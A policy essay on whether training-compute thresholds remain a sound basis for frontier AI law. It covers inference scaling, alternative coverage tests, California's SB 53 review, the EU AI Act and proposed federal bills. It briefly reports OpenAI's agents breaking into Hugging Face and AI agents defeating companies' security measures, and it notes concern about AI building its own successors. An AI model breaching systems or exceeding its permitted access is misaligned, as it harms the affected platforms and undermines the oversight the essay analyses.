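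Ord and Epoch can both be largely right, because the newest capabilities may always be expensive when they first appear, while the price of any particular one falls quickly. A model below a regulator's training threshold might therefore be dangerous at first only in the hands of people who can spend a great deal, and a few years later in the hands of many more. At Epoch's rates, a price of $50,000 would fall to $50 in three to four and a half years.

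### When a training threshold fails

Inference scaling undermines a threshold if a model below it can, with enough extra compute, do what the legislature feared from a model above it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. The table shows what closing such a gap would take at each end of his range, for an answer that would ordinarily cost one cent:

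| Gap in training compute | If 10 times the inference is worth 10 times the training | If it is worth 3 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times the inference; $0.10 | 125 times; $1.25 |
| 100 times | 100 times; $1 | About 16,000 times; $160 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times; $10 | About 2 million times; $19,000 |

The largest multiples are probably unrealistic for most tasks because performance would level off first, but developers are working to raise the point at which that happens. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

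The number of tasks matters as much as the price of each. Training a model with 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 would cost about $170 million more at $2 per H100-hour. The larger model would also have about three times as many parameters if its developer balanced size and data in the usual way, so an answer that cost one cent from the smaller model would cost about three cents from the larger one. If the smaller model needed 100 times its usual inference to match the larger one, each answer would cost $1. The smaller model would then be cheaper overall for up to about 175 million answers, and the larger one beyond that. If one in five of OpenAI's roughly one billion users asked a question on a given day, the total would pass that number in a single day.

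A company that wants to offer a capability to the public therefore has a strong financial reason to put it into the model through training, where regulators can use a threshold to detect it, but someone who needs only a few answers has no such reason. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that companies would sell models that were cheap to run, but would use much more compute per task for their own work or for a few customers.

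A few answers may be enough for serious misuse, as Ord points out about chemical and biological weapons. But repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which answers are right. A computer can quickly test whether an attack on a piece of software works, but testing a biological design takes a laboratory. The threat from repeated attempts is therefore greater in computer security than in biology, though longer reasoning could aid misuse in both.

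A training compute threshold therefore fails when extra inference makes a model below the threshold dangerous before the gains level off, at a price that someone with bad intentions can pay, and on a task where that person can recognise success. Almost anyone could pay $1, but a price of $20,000 would mostly limit the capability to companies, governments and organised criminals. The public would then face a narrower danger that could still be severe.

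Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models above a threshold also improve with more inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. Regulators can therefore reasonably expect a threshold to cover the leading models, but it gives them no assurance about the models below it.

Models above the threshold are also hard to test, because an evaluator has to choose how much compute the model may use, and a low limit can hide what it can do. On Epoch's list, Astra solved two problems with a $300 budget and five with a larger one. Ord points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess their most advanced models.

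### Putting longer reasoning back into training

Developers can also spend inference compute during training. Ord describes a cycle in which a model uses extra compute to produce better answers than it could give quickly, and its developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra compute. The cycle repeats with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero improved by playing 25,000 games against itself in each round, using search to choose its moves, and then training its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It went through about 1,160 rounds before it stopped improving.

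In October 2025, nobody knew whether the same cycle could take language models as far as it had taken Go programs. Ord called it plausible but noted that no laboratory had yet shown it working for language models. Many questions people ask a language model have no undisputed right answer, whereas every game of Go ends with a clear winner.

This use of inference is less of a problem for a compute threshold, since much of the extra compute counts toward the training total. But it could let a company improve its best models quickly without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

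### Chips, counting and timing

The other premises of the case for compute governance apply to inference to varying degrees. Inference still needs chips, and chip owners can still refuse to let others use them. It is also easy to count, because companies that sell access to models already charge by the token.

Detecting it is much harder. Suppose someone uses Llama 3.1 405B to make 100 attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long. Leaving out attention, the attempts take about 8 × 10^19 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 10% of their peak speed would finish in about 14 hours, and renting them would cost around $450. A training run of 10^26 operations takes more than a million times as much compute. An observer couldn't identify the job from the building or its electricity use, and a rule aimed at customers who rent very large amounts of compute wouldn't apply to it.

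Inference doesn't need one large data centre, so Ord expects that more companies will be able to supply it. This would make identity checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

Timing is also a difficulty. A government can insist on tests before a model is released, but inference has no equivalent period. Months after those tests, someone can decide to spend 1,000 times as much on a task, or find a better way to organise the model's attempts. If the weights are public, no company can notice either change.

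A strong counterargument is that access to chips matters more if capability depends on inference that uses a lot of compute. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The 750 or so H100s that a Chinese company may rent under the American rule of November 2026 could then handle only as many tasks as seven or eight could before the increase. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less, since anyone using them widely would still have to pay for the inference.

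The reply works for harms that depend on scale, such as running millions of automated workers or flooding a country with propaganda, but not for a harm that takes only one successful answer, because 16 chips running overnight may be enough to produce it. Compute-heavy inference therefore strengthens the case for limiting a rival country's total supply of chips, but does little to show that controlling chips can stop a small group.

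### Ansari's substitution principle

Governments could respond by regulating the use of models directly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and asks when they could replace rules that apply at earlier stages. Nine have a close counterpart among the hardware controls in his earlier study. For example, cloud providers can check the identity of customers who rent chips for training, and companies that sell access to a model can do the same for customers who use it.

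According to his "conditional substitution principle", a government can apply such a measure at either stage and get comparable coverage if two conditions hold:

- Most of the activity that the government wants to regulate takes place at the stage where the rule applies.
- People can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse, only to a limited extent.

If either condition fails, a rule at one stage misses whatever has moved to the other. Ansari argues that hardware-based controls then become more important, because training and inference both need chips. Three of his twenty measures depend on such controls. One restricts the countries where a model may run, which works only if someone can verify where the chips are. Another is a hardware-backed certificate showing how a model produced an output, which he estimates is roughly five to ten years away.

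The principle clarifies what a regulator needs to find out, but it is an argument, not an experimental result. Ansari doesn't say how much substitution is too much. He believes moving compute from training to inference is already the main source of capability at the frontier, which goes beyond the evidence. In Epoch's test, four recent models had the same budget as Astra and solved nothing. Whether his second condition holds seems to depend on the task: inference can replace a lot of training for problems that a model sometimes solves and a computer can check, but hardly any for problems that are too hard for the model.

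Fifteen of the twenty measures rely on technology that companies already sell, but his ratings also show how much rules on use depend on cooperation. He judges thirteen adequate against a user with few resources who tries to misuse someone else's system, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs models on its own chips, he judges none adequate and seventeen useless or nearly so, because most of the measures need the operator to report honestly. These are mainly one researcher's judgements. A second person checked seven of his twenty ratings of how ready the measures are for use and agreed with five.

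Rules on use raise a privacy problem that training rules mostly avoid. A regulator who examines inference may be looking at what individuals ask, rather than at a company's computing as in a training run. Ansari compares this to monitoring people's communications and notes that it is unclear how much existing privacy laws would allow. Regulating use may still be the only option for many countries, because they have no frontier developers or large training clusters to regulate but their citizens use the models every day.

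## Other measures a law could use

A legislature that doubts training compute still has to decide whom its law covers. Heim and Koessler compared the measures available in 2024 and concluded that training compute was the best one for a first filter. They listed much the same advantages as Pistillo and colleagues had, such as that it can be estimated early and checked by outsiders, and added that a developer can hardly reduce it without making the model worse.

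In their view, direct estimates of risk, tests of capability and compute adjusted for better algorithms all track risk more closely than training compute does, but are much harder to measure. Risk estimates are the least practical, because there is little historical data to calculate from and a model could cause harm in many ways.

Part of their case has aged. They thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match one with orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI has since roughly estimated that the reasoning methods of late 2024 were worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Compute's practical advantages have held up better, so a rival has to beat it on those as well as on risk:

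| Measure | Does it track risk? | Known before release? | Cost to measure | Can outsiders check it? | Whom it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well than in 2024 | Yes, usually before training | Low | To an order of magnitude | Developers of the largest models |
| Capability tests | More closely, but tests miss some abilities | Only once a model exists | High | Yes, with access to the model | Developers of models that score highly |
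| Number of users | Only how many people a failure would reach | No | Low, unless the weights are public | Partly | Popular products |
| Developer's revenue | Hardly | Yes | Very low | Yes, from audited accounts | Established companies |
| R&D spending | Indirectly | Yes | Moderate | Partly | Well-funded developers, even without a product |
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | More closely than raw compute | Roughly | High | Hardly | Developers with efficient methods, as well as large ones |
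| Inference compute | Mostly tracks popularity | No | Low, unless the weights are public | Partly, through cloud providers | Popular services |

### Capability tests

Capability tests measure something close to what a legislature cares about. Testers can give a model a benchmark, which is a standard set of problems, or have experts probe it for a particular dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler point out that neither method can easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Results can change with small differences in the wording of a prompt or with the stage of development at which the model is tested. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the regulator knows it has that ability, but a model that doesn't may still have it, because the testers may have prompted it badly or allowed it too little compute.

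Testing a model also costs far more than multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, so someone needs a cheap way to choose which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, argues that testing every new model would ruin start-ups, while the largest companies could easily pay. If a thorough set of tests cost $1 million per model (an invented figure), testing the 324 models that Epoch AI believed in 2025 had taken more than 10^23 operations to train would cost $324 million, and testing only the 33 on its list above 10^25 would cost $33 million.

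A compute threshold can miss the model it was designed to catch. The same essay suggested a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute that people expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. A threshold of 10^26 would have fitted that description, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less, so nobody would have had to test it.

The US government has already tried using capability to decide which models to cover. The executive order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary federal regime, relies on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models to do well or badly on it. But developers can't tell before training whether the government will cover their model, and independent researchers can't check the decision afterwards.

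Such decisions can come after a company has already paid for and trained a model, as happened that month with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House told OpenAI not to release it to the public yet, because of the same worries about cyberattacks that had blocked Anthropic's Fable a few weeks earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release.

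### Users and inference compute

The number of users measures how many people a failure would reach. That matters for a model that gives bad medical advice or treats some groups unfairly, but much less for one that helps a single person design a pathogen. A model also has no customers before its release, though the company could use it internally for months. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest using the number of users as a supplement to training compute, to identify the most widely used models.

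Total inference compute has much the same faults. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on Llama 3 8B and processes a trillion tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, the service uses 1.6 × 10^22 operations daily. The hundred long attempts at one problem described earlier used a far larger model but took only 8 × 10^19 operations, or 200 times less. Any threshold low enough to cover those attempts would also cover every popular chatbot.

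Inference compute is more informative when a regulator knows what it is used for. A panel advising Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel was worried about AI systems that build their own successors, and the compute a company devotes to that work gives some indication of the company's progress. The company would have to count this compute separately from its other internal use of AI. Anthropic's published accounts, for example, don't make this separation.

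### Compute adjusted for efficiency

"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods since some starting date. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years

C_eff = C × g^t

If better training methods triple effective compute each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in October 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26 when measured against the methods of October 2023. That is well above the American states' figure. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for the rate of progress, which puts the model's effective compute between 5.8 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27. The highest figure is about 26 times the lowest, whereas the two standard estimates of raw training compute usually differ by less than a factor of two.

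An industry average is also a poor guide to any one company's progress. A developer could measure its own progress by training small models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same loss. But the gain might differ at full scale, and the comparison leaves out most post-training. To check the result, a regulator would need to see the methods, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

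A simpler option is to change the threshold itself by a rule. A threshold that started at 10^26 in October 2023 and fell threefold every year would have stood at 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. Heim and Koessler mention a different rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest model, at about 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, more than 13 times as high as under the first rule. It would also rise whenever a new model used more compute than any before it.

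The two rules differ because they serve different purposes. A falling threshold is meant to track a fixed level of ability, which makes sense if a model becomes dangerous once it can do some particular thing. A rising threshold tracks the leading companies, which suits a government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities. The European law is closer to the second purpose, since it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

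### Revenue and R&D spending

Revenue takes the least extra work to measure, since accountants already audit it. California's legislators added it to SB 53 to protect start-ups. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test alongside the compute test in the definition of a large developer. By September the figure was $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the law by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary.

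Revenue hardly tracks risk, and it lags behind events. California's law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February 2027 won't become a large developer until January 2028, and it could release several models in the meantime.

R&D spending is closer to what a regulator wants to know, and it would cover a laboratory that sells nothing yet. But it can miss followers, which spend less because they can skip many of a leader's experiments. A threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D compute would have covered OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million over comparable periods. Companies also have some freedom in how they account for such spending, as OpenAI's 2024 figures showed.

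### Regulating the developer

A law can attach its duties to a company rather than to individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Dean Ball had warned in 2024 that decentralised training could defeat compute thresholds.

Much of what earlier sections found about training compute favours regulating companies as a whole. Many precautions are company-wide, such as protecting weights from theft and controlling what employees do with unreleased models. A duty to take them applies whether or not anyone has decided that an experiment has become a finished model, and it continues to apply when the company finds a more efficient way to train. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish says, a per-model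 threshold at that level would exempt most of Anthropic's products, while a rule for the company would cover them all.

The state laws already focus partly on the developer rather than the model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and the law's duties fall on that person. But the law still applies only to developers with at least one model above 10^26 operations, and many of the duties concern only models of that size.

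Other proposals focus less on the model and more on its developer. A California ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by the scale of their operations and by whether they do substantial AI research in the state. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would have the government examine covered developers and require them to report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research.

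A test of company size could miss a small company that builds something dangerous, such as a start-up that distils a stronger model or trains one on viral genomes. It would also catch too many companies, because a supermarket chain has more revenue than most AI laboratories. Regulating developers settles who carries the duties, but to identify those developers the law must also test what a company does. The possible tests are the ones already discussed, and they have the same faults.

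A poor measure matters more when a law imposes heavier duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Publishing a safety framework costs a company far less than delaying a release, so covering some harmless companies is a smaller problem under a transparency law than under a licensing law.

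### Both tests, or either

Legislators can combine measures. A law with two tests covers fewer companies than either test would alone if a company must meet both, and more if meeting one is enough.

California and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises this clear and limited scope, although the foundation, a libertarian think tank, also thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better. The revenue test doesn't extend the law to capable models trained with little compute, and the California Assembly's September 2025 amendments explicitly excluded models below the compute threshold.

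Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input the model accepts, its capabilities and its users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as algorithms improve, without a new law.

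Only a rule like the European one addresses Hooker's objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous models, but someone still has to notice those models. A developer whose model is below the 10^25 threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, which would have to rely on published benchmark scores, a whistleblower or an accident. According to Transformer, some versions of California's SB 1047 would have required evaluations of models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Developers would have had to identify these models themselves, by first testing them to find out whether the law required an evaluation.

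### California's review and the Hugging Face breach

The dispute over these choices sharpened in late 2026. The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and the first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department is supposed to make sure "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and to follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It asked the public for comments by June 1, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models were below the threshold. The comments can't have dealt with either event. As of August, a State of California register showed no report from the department.

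Meanwhile Newsom had started a second review. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and people who had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. In November the order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had helped write the standard case for compute governance two years earlier.

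McCandlish says a California review found that the 10^26 threshold had left incidents such as the Hugging Face breach out of scope. He may mean the November report, but the main proposals in the press release that announced it, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), concern other things. They include mandatory standards, independent testing, and powers to shut down dangerous models and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The press release says the standards should apply to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu news agency report, describes them as rules for major developers. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature acts on them.

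A lower compute threshold might not have been enough to bring the breach under SB 53. The law treats loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software platform would not normally do. According to CalMatters, the November report's proposals would also widen the range of incidents that companies must report and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours.

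### The proposal to start at 10^25

Anthropic proposes covering large developers starting at 10^25 operations, and there is a reasonable technical case for that figure. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators leave a margin of about one order of magnitude for future improvements in post-training, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25. A threshold that fell by a factor of three each year would also have dropped below 10^25 about a year before Anthropic made its proposal.

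David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the change would burden smaller developers. He has a point if the compute figure is considered alone. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Twelve developers had trained models above that level by mid-2025.

But the proposal applies to large developers. If California keeps its current definition of "large", a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would have no new duties, and the objection would apply mainly to companies just above that figure. Many of those companies sell in Europe, where the 10^25 threshold already applies. Sacks's objection would be stronger if the state lowered the threshold for every frontier developer, because the lighter duties apply regardless of revenue.

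Both sides have something to gain. The proposal would bring more of Anthropic's models under the law, but the company already has to meet the European rules, so a similar threshold at home would cost it less than it would cost an American competitor that stays out of Europe. Sacks invests in young technology companies, and the administration he advised has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Newsom has interests too. CalMatters describes him as widely expected to run for president, and he promoted the November recommendations during a visit to Washington.

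Few of the experts are entirely outside the dispute either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies the law should cover as one of California's important early choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on that report and on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which SB 53 built on, has since moved to Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, joined OpenAI in 2026, a year after his paper with Ramakrishnan appeared. These moves don't discredit the earlier work, but they leave fewer people who know the subject well and have no stake in which companies the law covers.

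### The federal bills

Congress could make California's decision irrelevant. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that it came out in the same week as the executive order and OpenAI's own plan for a federal law. By July they had introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, which thezvi wrote before studying the bill in detail, it would turn much of the California and New York laws into federal law and permanently override the states.

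The bill's strictest rules, a full licensing system, would apply only to companies with very large revenues and very large spending on AI. This covers developers by size, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Like California, the bill requires a company to meet both tests, so one that matched the leaders while spending much less would need no licence. Legislators may struggle to agree on these definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have delayed legislation before.

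Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that the regulator could move the Act's thresholds, and some fear that a hostile official would use this power against developers who publish their weights. thezvi replies that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks while also guaranteeing that anyone may publish any model, whatever officials learn about it. The power to move a threshold is also the simplest way to fix an outdated one. California's legislature kept that power for itself, and its members could introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, three days after Anthropic's disclosure.
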